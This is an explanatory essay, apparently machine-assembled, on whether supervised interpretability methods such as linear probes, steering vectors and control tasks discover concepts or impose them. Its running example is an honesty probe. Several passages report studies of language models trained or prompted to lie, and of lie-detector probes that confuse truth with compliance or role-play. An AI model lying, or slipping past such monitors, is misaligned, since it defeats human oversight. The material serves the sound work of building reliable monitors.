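# Telling discovered structure apart from structure imposed by supervised interpretability methods

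## What does it mean to find a concept in a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers learned in training rather than chosen by a person. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what those steps do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with an idea that people already have, such as honesty or grammatical tense, and search the network for a part that corresponds to it.

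The concept-based search usually needs examples that a person or another program has labeled as showing the concept or not. It returns a specific result, such as a direction or a unit, which researchers often report as the network's own concept. Sometimes they are right, but the structure can also come from the labels and the fitting procedure, or the network can have the structure but the researchers give it the wrong name. The main result may look the same in all three cases.

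### Looking for honesty

Suppose a researcher wants to find honesty in a language model, a network that predicts text. The researcher asks the model 200 factual questions and collects its one-sentence replies. The researcher keeps the model's own true answer in 100 replies, substitutes a false answer in the other 100, and labels each reply 1 for honest or 0 for dishonest.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) defines a lie as a model's assertion of something it believes to be false, where "belief" is shorthand for what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. Sincere errors therefore don't count as lies.

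As the model processes a sentence, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each word or piece of a word. That vector is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly released model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. An activation is therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept direction is a vector in that space along which the concept supposedly varies, with honest sentences further along it than dishonest ones. The simplest recipe for a direction v subtracts one average activation from the other:

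v = mean(h over honest sentences) − mean(h over dishonest sentences)

Here h is a sentence's activation, and a new sentence's score is h · v / ‖v‖, the length of its activation along v. Al Zami and colleagues use the same kind of formula, with the sign reversed, on activations from a model playing deceptive and honest characters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares this method with logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, two other standard ways to fit a straight boundary between groups.

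A direction fitted to a set of sentences tends to do well on those same sentences, so the researcher fits it on 150 sentences and tests it on another 50, called the held-out data. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest sentence scores above a randomly chosen dishonest one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and an AUC near 0 means the direction ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

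The researcher could use any of these label-informed, or supervised, methods:

- A linear probe takes in activations and their labels. It gives out one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and the weighted sum predicts the label of a new sentence.
- A steering vector starts from activations on contrasting examples, such as the honest and dishonest pairs in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), and the method gives out a single vector. The researcher adds that vector to the activations during a run, to change what the model writes.
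- A concept bottleneck model needs inputs with two sets of labels, one for the concepts and one for the final task, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) explains. Training gives out a network that predicts the named concepts first and computes its output from those predictions.
- A supervised dictionary takes in a large stock of activations, with labels for at least some of them. It gives out a set of feature vectors whose weighted sum approximates each activation, and the labels fix what particular features stand for.

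### Four claims that run together

Say the probe reaches an AUC of 0.95 on the 50 held-out sentences, and the researcher announces an honesty direction. That could mean any of the following:

1. A probe can predict the honesty label from the activations.
2. The network has a variable that matches honesty.
3. The network's output depends on that variable.
4. The variable was there before the method, or the training labels, acted.

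The AUC supports only the claim about prediction. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a network's activations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough classifier could therefore predict the property as well from the activations as from the text. A linear probe is more limited because it can use only a weighted sum of the activations, but its success still shows only that the label is easy to decode. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) work through the parallel case of a model refusing requests. Evidence of this kind can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

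Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, borrows three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science, which together require more than a match between a variable and a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. The last criterion is needed because a bare correlation cannot misrepresent anything. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates this with a brain area assumed to respond identically to faces and to face-like objects. Information alone does not make the response to a face-like object an error; that takes the further assumption that faces are what matters for the task. A variable for honesty would misrepresent a reply if it took its "honest" value on a false reply and later layers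 then processed that reply as they process true ones.

Philosophers disagree about this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. One can also reasonably argue that having a matching variable cannot be separated from that variable's effect on the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that, at least in some cases, an internal state's causal role captures its content, so that the state stands for whatever the corresponding variable stands for in a good causal model of the computation. If so, establishing that the network has an honesty variable requires examining what the variable does.

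In experiments, though, a researcher can push on a direction and change the output without knowing what the direction stands for. Pushing on the supposed honesty direction might make replies more truthful by making them more cautious. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against claiming that a component has a particular meaning merely because it is decodable, matters to behaviour and has effects that researchers can switch off and restore. It calls for matched interventions first. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a successful intervention shows that intervening at that location changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not establish that it has touched *the* refusal mechanism.

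The network may also have no single variable for honesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five types of truth generalized to the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The word "honesty" could cover several things that the network computes separately, in which case the 200 factual replies sample only one of them.

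The claim about timing is the easiest to forget because it seems to hold automatically for a probe fitted to a finished network. It does not hold automatically for methods that train or alter the network. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) distinguishes features that a method discovers from features that training positions on purpose. The honesty unit in a concept bottleneck is in the second group, because someone chose to train the network to have it.

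### How a finding can mislead

A fitted artifact is a pattern that comes from the method's fitting and is absent from the network. One is very easy to produce in the honesty example, where the researcher fits 4,096 weights to 150 sentences. Matching every label means satisfying 150 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, those equations have infinitely many solutions for *any* choice of labels, so the researcher could label the sentences by tossing a coin and still get a probe that sorts all 150 correctly.

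Held-out data expose this crude version, since coin-toss labels on 50 new sentences bring accuracy back to about 50%. Less crude versions survive. With 50 test sentences, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the researcher fits a probe at each of the 32 layers and reports the best one, and the 32 results are independent, the winner will average about 65% with nothing there to find. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.)

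A mislabelled variable is a real internal variable that has been given the wrong name. The honest replies among the researcher's 200 sentences also do what the user asked, and the model would probably have produced them anyway. A direction for compliance, or for likely text, would therefore separate the sentences just as well as a direction for honesty.

This has happened to published lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction and a wrong answer follows it. The prompt asks for a sum such as 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets; the correct answer then appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. They scored nine versions of earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B by how well each ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Eight got AUCs between 0.03 and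 0.39, which means they usually ranked the wrong but compliant answer higher. The ninth got 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. Two of the eight had perfect scores on a test that set truth against likelihood, so a probe that distinguishes truth from likelihood can still confuse truth with compliance.

Sometimes the label can be predicted without access to the network. In a set of lies that Al Zami and colleagues studied, models deny knowing answers that they demonstrably can give. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge ranks the lies above the honest replies with an AUC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also compared the lies with identically worded honest denials. In that comparison, at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, every direction they had built from deceptive and honest characters scored within the range of random directions.

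Unused information is information that a probe can read from activations but that does not affect the output. For example, false sentences often join words that rarely go together, and the activations may encode this even though nothing downstream depends on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the probe separately from the original model, so its accuracy does not show what the model does with the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks almost as accurately as from a matching network trained on sentences of mixed tense, where tense was needed. Its accuracy was 82.8% for the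 first network and 82.9% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

An installed concept is structure that training on labels, or an intervention, put into the network. Suppose the researcher retrains the model with a bottleneck unit named "honest", fitted to the 200 labels. If training goes well, the unit predicts the label and the output depends on it, but neither fact shows whether the original model had any such structure. Steering has the same problem, since the added vector may push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Installing a concept isn't wrong in itself, and Sharkey and colleagues see it as an advantage of bottlenecks that the parts with assigned concepts are more likely to matter causally. But it is a mistake to report the unit as a discovery about how the model worked before retraining.

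### Why labels create the risk

All the label-informed methods involve a division of labour. The researcher fixes the question, and an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, returns the best answer it can find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this a general form. A researcher chooses a set E of admissible explanations, a distribution of questions about the network, and a measure of error. The method then looks for

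e* = argmin L(e), over all e in E

where L(e) is the average error that explanation e makes on those questions. For the honesty probe, E contains every possible direction, and the questions all ask for the label of some sentence. The optimiser cannot answer "none of these". One direction out of E will have the lowest error even if the network has no honesty variable, and it comes back as 4,096 numbers without a name. The name comes from the heading that the researcher put on the column of labels. (Methods that use no labels postpone the naming, which brings difficulties of its own.)

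The paper calls the smallest error that any candidate achieves, min L(e), the residual risk. A high value means that no direction in E fits well. Even when the value is low, very different explanations may fit equally well, and the error measures only what L was chosen to test. For example, a direction that predicts labels with almost no error has not been tested for whether the output depends on it. Comparing the result with a null model, built to lack the structure, helps to show whether a low error is evidence of that structure.

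Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case in which the labels cannot determine, even in principle, which of two concepts a probe has found. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model's task is to report it truthfully to an ally and to report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on ally conversations to predict one has exactly the same weights as a probe fitted to predict the other. On a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to every rival, this probe's AUC for truth in rival conversations was 0.006 at the final layer. Probes fitted on ally and rival conversations together scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival ones, so the comparison shows that the truth remained readable but not how much of the gain came from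 separating the two concepts. No number of extra ally conversations could have separated them.

The honesty researcher is in much the same position with 200 sentences in which honest, likely and obedient replies coincide. Adding sentences in which they differ helps. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on data that included such conflicts, and it passed all three of their tests for confusions. But this method only addresses confusions that someone has thought of. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes also passed all three tests almost perfectly, yet its AUC fell to 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that there are more confounding factors to identify.

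## Does an accurate probe show that the network encodes the concept?

A probe is a classifier in its own right, so its accuracy depends on what the classifier can learn as well as on what the activations hold. For a yes-or-no label such as honesty, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns an activation h into a probability:

p(honest | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation h, and b is a constant. The probe classifies a sentence as honest whenever w · h + b is above zero, so its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. Researchers report w, which is perpendicular to this surface, as the concept direction. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−t(w · h + b))) over the labelled examples, where t is +1 for an honest sentence and −1 for a dishonest one.

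### How many labels a probe can memorise

A linear probe in d dimensions can perfectly separate any d + 1 points in general position by label, whatever the labels are. General position means that no point lies in the flat space through the others. For example, three points in a plane are in general position if they are not all on one line.

The proof is short. Call the points h₀, h₁, …, h_d and give each a target tᵢ of +1 or −1. The probe needs w · hᵢ + b = tᵢ for every point. Subtracting the equation for h₀ from each of the others leaves

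w · (hᵢ − h₀) = tᵢ − t₀, for i = 1, …, d

These are d equations in d unknown weights. Because the points are in general position, the difference vectors are linearly independent, so a solution exists for every choice of targets. The bias is then b = t₀ − w · h₀. With d + 2 points, at least one labelling can't be separated. For example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. But the share of labellings that are separable falls slowly as points are added, and is still half at 2(d + 1) points.

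This is why a probe could fit the coin-toss labels in the honesty example. In 4,096 dimensions the guarantee covers up to 4,097 points, so a probe could just as easily match 1,000 randomly labelled sentences, under any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and still be right only about half the time on new ones. (Duplicate sentences would break the guarantee, since identical activations can't receive different answers.)

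Real probing data are often separable too. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six datasets at 28 layers each and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Logistic regression has no finite solution in such cases, because multiplying w and b by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss. Gao and colleagues restore a finite solution by adding a penalty on the size of w. Separability alone is weak evidence that the network encodes the concept. On a hate-speech dataset, 26 of the 28 layers were separable in training, yet the best-layer accuracy of their probes on new examples was only 74–79% across six models.

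Testing a probe on held-out sentences shows whether it has memorised the training sentences, but not whether it has memorised individual words, because the same words appear in both sets.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model of the time built from recurrent networks, and probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For each probe they built a control task:

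1. List every word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, with common tags more likely, and keep it fixed.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in training and test sentences alike.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these tags, and test it on held-out sentences.

The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, since it can be a noun or a verb. Its control tag never changes and has nothing to do with grammar. To get it right, a probe has to recognise the word from the activation and have learned that word's arbitrary tag in training. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

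selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The multilayer probes gained a tenth of a point over the linear probe on the real task and about 22 points on the arbitrary tags. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right, so using a linear probe limits memorisation but does not prevent it. Cutting the probe with one hidden layer from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. Such remedies aim to close the gap between training and test scores, but memorising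 words' tags does not create that gap.

The errors also suggest that a flexible probe can create a distinction itself. The probe with one hidden layer often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang guess that it picked up signs of plurality and of being a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the category it reported was partly a product of fitting the probe.

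### What control accuracy measures

Subtracting control accuracy corrects for the probe's own learning only if control accuracy depends only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. If random tags guaranteed that the activations held nothing relevant to the control task, a probe should learn the task equally well from any activations. But control accuracy fell for every method they tried when they ran the same task on a GPT-2 with random weights.

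| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control tags are a function of the word, so the control task is easy when the word is easy to read from the activations. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the network keeps word identity in an accessible form, and selectivity alone is not enough to tell which.

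The choice of measure changes which method looks best. In the prompting method, Li and colleagues learned a set of vectors to place before the sentence so that GPT-2 would produce the tag. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. But on the random network it scored 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learned the least on its own. Logistic regression beats the multilayer probe on both measures, so the measures disagree only on where prompting ranks.

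Hewitt and Liang had already found that selectivity depends on the representation. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity was harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity seems safest for comparing probes on the same activations, because across layers or networks it mixes differences in how readable the grammar and the words are.

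In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran control tasks at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative throughout for two properties, the length of a word's grammatical link to another word and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so the control tasks' arbitrary word labels were easier to read than the real ones. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so the negative values don't show that the activations held no syntax.

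Wang and colleagues also found the opposite distortion when they probed for statistics about word sequences. No sequence appeared in both the training and test data, so the control probe had nothing to reuse and scored below zero. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly argues that control tasks do not apply to its character-counting probes, because no word appears in both training and test data, which already prevents memorisation by word.

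A control task tests only for the shortcut it copies. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore assigns its control labels by position instead of by word. Another control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels.

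Random labels for each word would not make sense for the researcher with 200 honest and dishonest replies, because the labels belong to whole replies. If several replies concern the same city, a better control would give each city a random label. If every reply concerns something different, that control will score at chance and give no information about the probe. Neither version would show that the honest replies are also the obedient ones, because random labels do not depend on obedience.

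### From encoded to used

Suppose the probe passes. The network may still do nothing with what the probe reads, as with the tense information that Ravichander and colleagues found in a network that had no use for it. The standard next step is to remove the probe's direction while the network runs. With u = w / ‖w‖, the researcher replaces each activation by

h′ = h − (h · u)u

This sets the activation's component along u to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The later layers then compute from h′, and the researcher checks whether the output gets worse.

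In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that category relations were linearly readable in all four models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the corresponding directions often had only weak control over the predicted words.

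Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a few active features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe therefore gives weight to many features that have little effect on the answer when removed. But the difference was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on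 the other half. Removing features that ranked high in both then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe.

### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

Researchers take a large drop in performance after such a removal as evidence that the network needed the information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it did not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that both conclusions assume the removal worked. Researchers can check this with little compute by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the information is gone, the new probe should fail.

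Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), composing a sequence of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Each combination was trained four times, giving 60 cases. In 58 of them, the probe refitted after the direction was removed came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. For Mamba, one of the five designs, probe accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. For a transformer on brackets, it stayed at 1.000, although removing the direction lowered the network's task accuracy by close to a third.

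A two-number activation is enough to explain both outcomes. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the second copy remains. The 6% effect that Tiwari and colleagues found after removing features has the same limitation, since other features may have carried the same information about truth.

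Removing one direction can sometimes be enough. In the example, the average activation is (1, 1) when y = 1 and (0, 0) when y = 0, so the difference between the averages points along (1, 1). Removing that direction turns every activation into (0, 0), which erases y. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no label, the LEACE method removes at most one direction, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. The fault that Jiang found therefore comes from removing the probe's own direction, which has to separate the classes but need not capture all the information about the label.

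A score can have the same mean in two classes and still be informative as a ranking. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the AUC is 0.9.

Jiang's own remedy is to keep going: fit a probe, remove its direction, refit, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or a budget runs out. The researcher then removes all the collected directions at once from the running network and compares the damage with that from an equally large random set. Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy above chance. On parity and permutations, removing single directions had cost between 0 and 4.9%. Removing the whole set cost 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, against at most 3.9% for random sets. (Another test in the paper gives larger single-direction losses on parity, about 19% for Mamba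 and 32% for the transformer, so the near-zero figures do not hold under every protocol.)

These results show that a near-zero result from one direction can be badly misleading, but they are weaker evidence that networks generally use readable information. Jiang trained every network to output the same label that the probe predicts, and most of the nine high figures come from the last of four layers, where little remains except the final read-out. One would expect erasing every linear trace of the answer just before the network gives it to ruin the answer. The bracket task provides stronger evidence because the transformer's label was already readable at the first layer. Removing 32 of 128 dimensions at that layer eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, while removing a random 32 eliminated 4%.

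The method also works less well in larger networks. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Removing up to 256 directions reduced their performance on parity by 71% and 89%, while removing random sets reduced it by less than 3%. But across both models and two tasks, only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit on removed directions, and the results varied widely between runs. By contrast, after Jiang removed 23 directions from one small Mamba network, a new probe scored 0.514 on parity, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network still solved the task. These tests only measure linear readability, so information could survive in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read.

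### What an accurate, selective probe supports

If the honesty probe does well on new replies and clearly beats a control matched to the likely shortcut, the researcher can conclude that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the honesty label, and that memorising the items in the control would not explain the result. That may be enough to build a monitor, provided that future replies resemble the tested ones.

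An accurate probe doesn't identify a unique honesty direction. Gao and colleagues refitted their probes 20 times for each layer, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide. The typical average across layers was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty on w and 0.81 when they left it fixed. A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, which is a large difference if the direction is supposed to be a fixed part of the network.

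A failed probe would not have shown that honesty was absent, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear readability. The square illustrates the difference, because a multilayer probe can perfectly separate the two diagonal pairs of corners and no linear probe can. Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads requires an intervention, with a refitted probe to confirm that the removal worked. Even a successful removal would not establish that the probe reads honesty, because a probe trained on these replies could be reading obedience, and erasing obedience would damage the output too.

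## What if the labels track something else?

A nuisance variable is a property, such as obedience in the honesty example, that varies with the label but is not the concept. Simple algebra shows how such a property becomes part of a fitted direction.

### How a nuisance variable enters the direction

Let c be 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a dishonest one, and let s be 1 for an obedient reply and 0 for a disobedient one. Suppose that each activation is a sum:

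h = c·u + s·v + noise

The vector u is what honesty adds to the activation and v is what obedience adds. The noise averages to zero in both groups. (Real activations need not add up this neatly.) The group averages are then

mean(h | c = 1) = u + P(s = 1 | c = 1)·v

mean(h | c = 0) = P(s = 1 | c = 0)·v

and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction:

d = u + [P(s = 1 | c = 1) − P(s = 1 | c = 0)]·v

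The bracket is the difference between the rate of obedience among honest replies and the rate among dishonest ones. Drawing more sentences in the same way will make the estimate of d more precise, but it won't shrink this difference. If s is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no property, the bracket becomes the difference between the averages of s in the two groups.

Suppose 80% of the honest replies and 20% of the dishonest ones are obedient, u has length 1, and v is perpendicular to u with length 2. The obedience part of d then has length (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2, and d has length √(1 + 1.44) ≈ 1.56. The cosine similarity of d is 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64 with u and 1.2/1.56 ≈ 0.77 with v, so the "honesty direction" is closer to obedience than to honesty.

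Held-out data from the same source would not reveal this. Without noise, the scores h · d are 3.4 for honest obedient replies, 2.4 for dishonest obedient ones, 1 for honest disobedient ones and 0 for dishonest disobedient ones. An honest reply scores below a dishonest one only when the honest reply is disobedient and the dishonest one is obedient. This happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. The AUC would be 0.75 if obedience were equally common in both groups, and 0.36 if the two percentages were swapped.

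Now let u be zero, so the network has no honesty variable. The direction becomes 0.6·v. With little noise, a probe along this direction detects obedience almost perfectly. Since obedience matches the honesty label in 80% of replies, the probe reaches 80% accuracy on honesty.

The fitting method matters too. With no noise, logistic regression would recover u in the first example, because u alone separates the groups. With noise, obedience helps predict the label, so logistic regression uses it too. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the spread within each group. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, its direction has a cosine of about 0.81 with u, up from 0.64. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that a related step, whitening the activations before fitting, often makes probes less reliant on spurious correlations, even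 when nobody knows what they are. Orthogonalization requires measuring the nuisance variable. Neither whitening nor orthogonalization can help when s and c agree on every example.

No fitting method is best in all cases. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recommends the difference of means when the nuisance variable is independent of truth, so that the bracket is zero, but its direction v overlaps with truth's direction u. The difference of means then returns u, while logistic regression tilts away from u to reduce interference from v.

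### When the correlation changes

The correlation between a statement's probability and its truth can even change sign from one dataset to another. Marks and Tegmark measured the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to simple statements about where cities are. The correlation with truth was +0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 for versions containing "not". This makes sense because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false.

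Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to similar statements without "not". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind, but their AUC on the negated versions was close to 0. Probes fitted the same way in the middle layers worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes may capture surface features rather than truth. Mixing statements with their opposites in the training data brings the gap for such a feature closer to zero, and Marks and Tegmark found that this mixing improved generalization.

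Role-play gives another example. Von Klinski and colleagues collected honest answers from models prompted to be a helpful assistant, and false ones from the same models prompted to be, say, a conspiracy theorist. In this data, the prompt predicts the label perfectly. One earlier probe, which reads the model's activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?", reached an AUC of 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both honest and false answers after each character's prompt, its AUC fell to 0.328. Another probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data had paired honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, which made the gap for the prompt zero. But that probe scored only 0.032 on their test of truth against compliance, so a gap for compliance remained.

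If the gap is 1, as it is between the true bit and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's ally conversations, very different directions can fit the training data. Jayabahu fitted one probe to ally conversations with one version of the prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, and a second probe to ally conversations with a different prompt. Both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations with the first prompt, the first probe's AUC for truth was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

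The problem also occurs in image classifiers. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars. For each object, they collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although the second probe was trained without any images of the object, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, but part of that similarity comes from the design, since the second probe was trained on the first one's false positives. The accuracy is stronger evidence of the problem, although some of the false positives may share real parts of the concept, such as the legs and tail that a cow shares with a horse.

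### Correctness and the model's own preferences

The model's preference among the answers to a question is a particularly awkward nuisance variable. A good model usually prefers the correct answer, so almost any dataset labelled for correctness is also approximately labelled for preference. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this preference, rather than the named concept, organizes the directions that researchers find for correctness, safety and social bias.

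Many different replies can give the same answer. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", for instance, answer a question about Australia's capital in the same way. Yu and colleagues call the set of all replies that give answer a to question q its answer basin, and the basin's total probability its mass:

m(a) = sum of P(y | q) over all replies y that give answer a

For questions with listed answers, they estimated mass from the model's scores for the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options. They hypothesize that one direction, shared across questions, ranks answers by mass once the model has processed them. A second direction, readable before the model answers, tracks how concentrated the mass is on a few answers. Probes for concentration ordered pairs of new questions correctly 63–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

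The main test separates correctness from mass. Yu and colleagues used two sizes each of the openly released language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, with questions from ARC-Challenge (correctness in school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). They trained one probe on pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and another on pairs in which it had much less. The correct answer was the positive example for both probes. Each probe then chose answers to the same held-out questions.

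The baseline was to choose the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of model and task, the probes trained on agreement beat this baseline and the probes trained on conflict fell below it. In the formula, agreement gives roughly u + g·v and conflict gives roughly u − g·v, where v is the direction for mass and g is the size of the gap. If u dominated, both probes would favour correct answers.

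Yu and colleagues call this a reversal, but a probe that scores below the baseline doesn't necessarily rank answers backwards. The baseline is 50–65% accurate on ARC-Challenge, where choosing at random among four options would be 25% accurate, so a probe could score below the baseline and still favour correct answers.

Their other probing experiment is harder to explain away. Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the higher-mass one as the positive example. The probes never saw a correct answer in training, but they often picked one out on new questions:

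| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, trained on wrong answers | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

Some of the advantage may come from the choice of baseline. The mass estimates come from prompts that list all the options, which lets the model compare them, while the baseline scores each answer alone. Choosing the highest-mass option would be a fairer baseline. Even so, a probe can select correct answers without having learned the difference between correct and incorrect, so selecting them doesn't show that it reads correctness.

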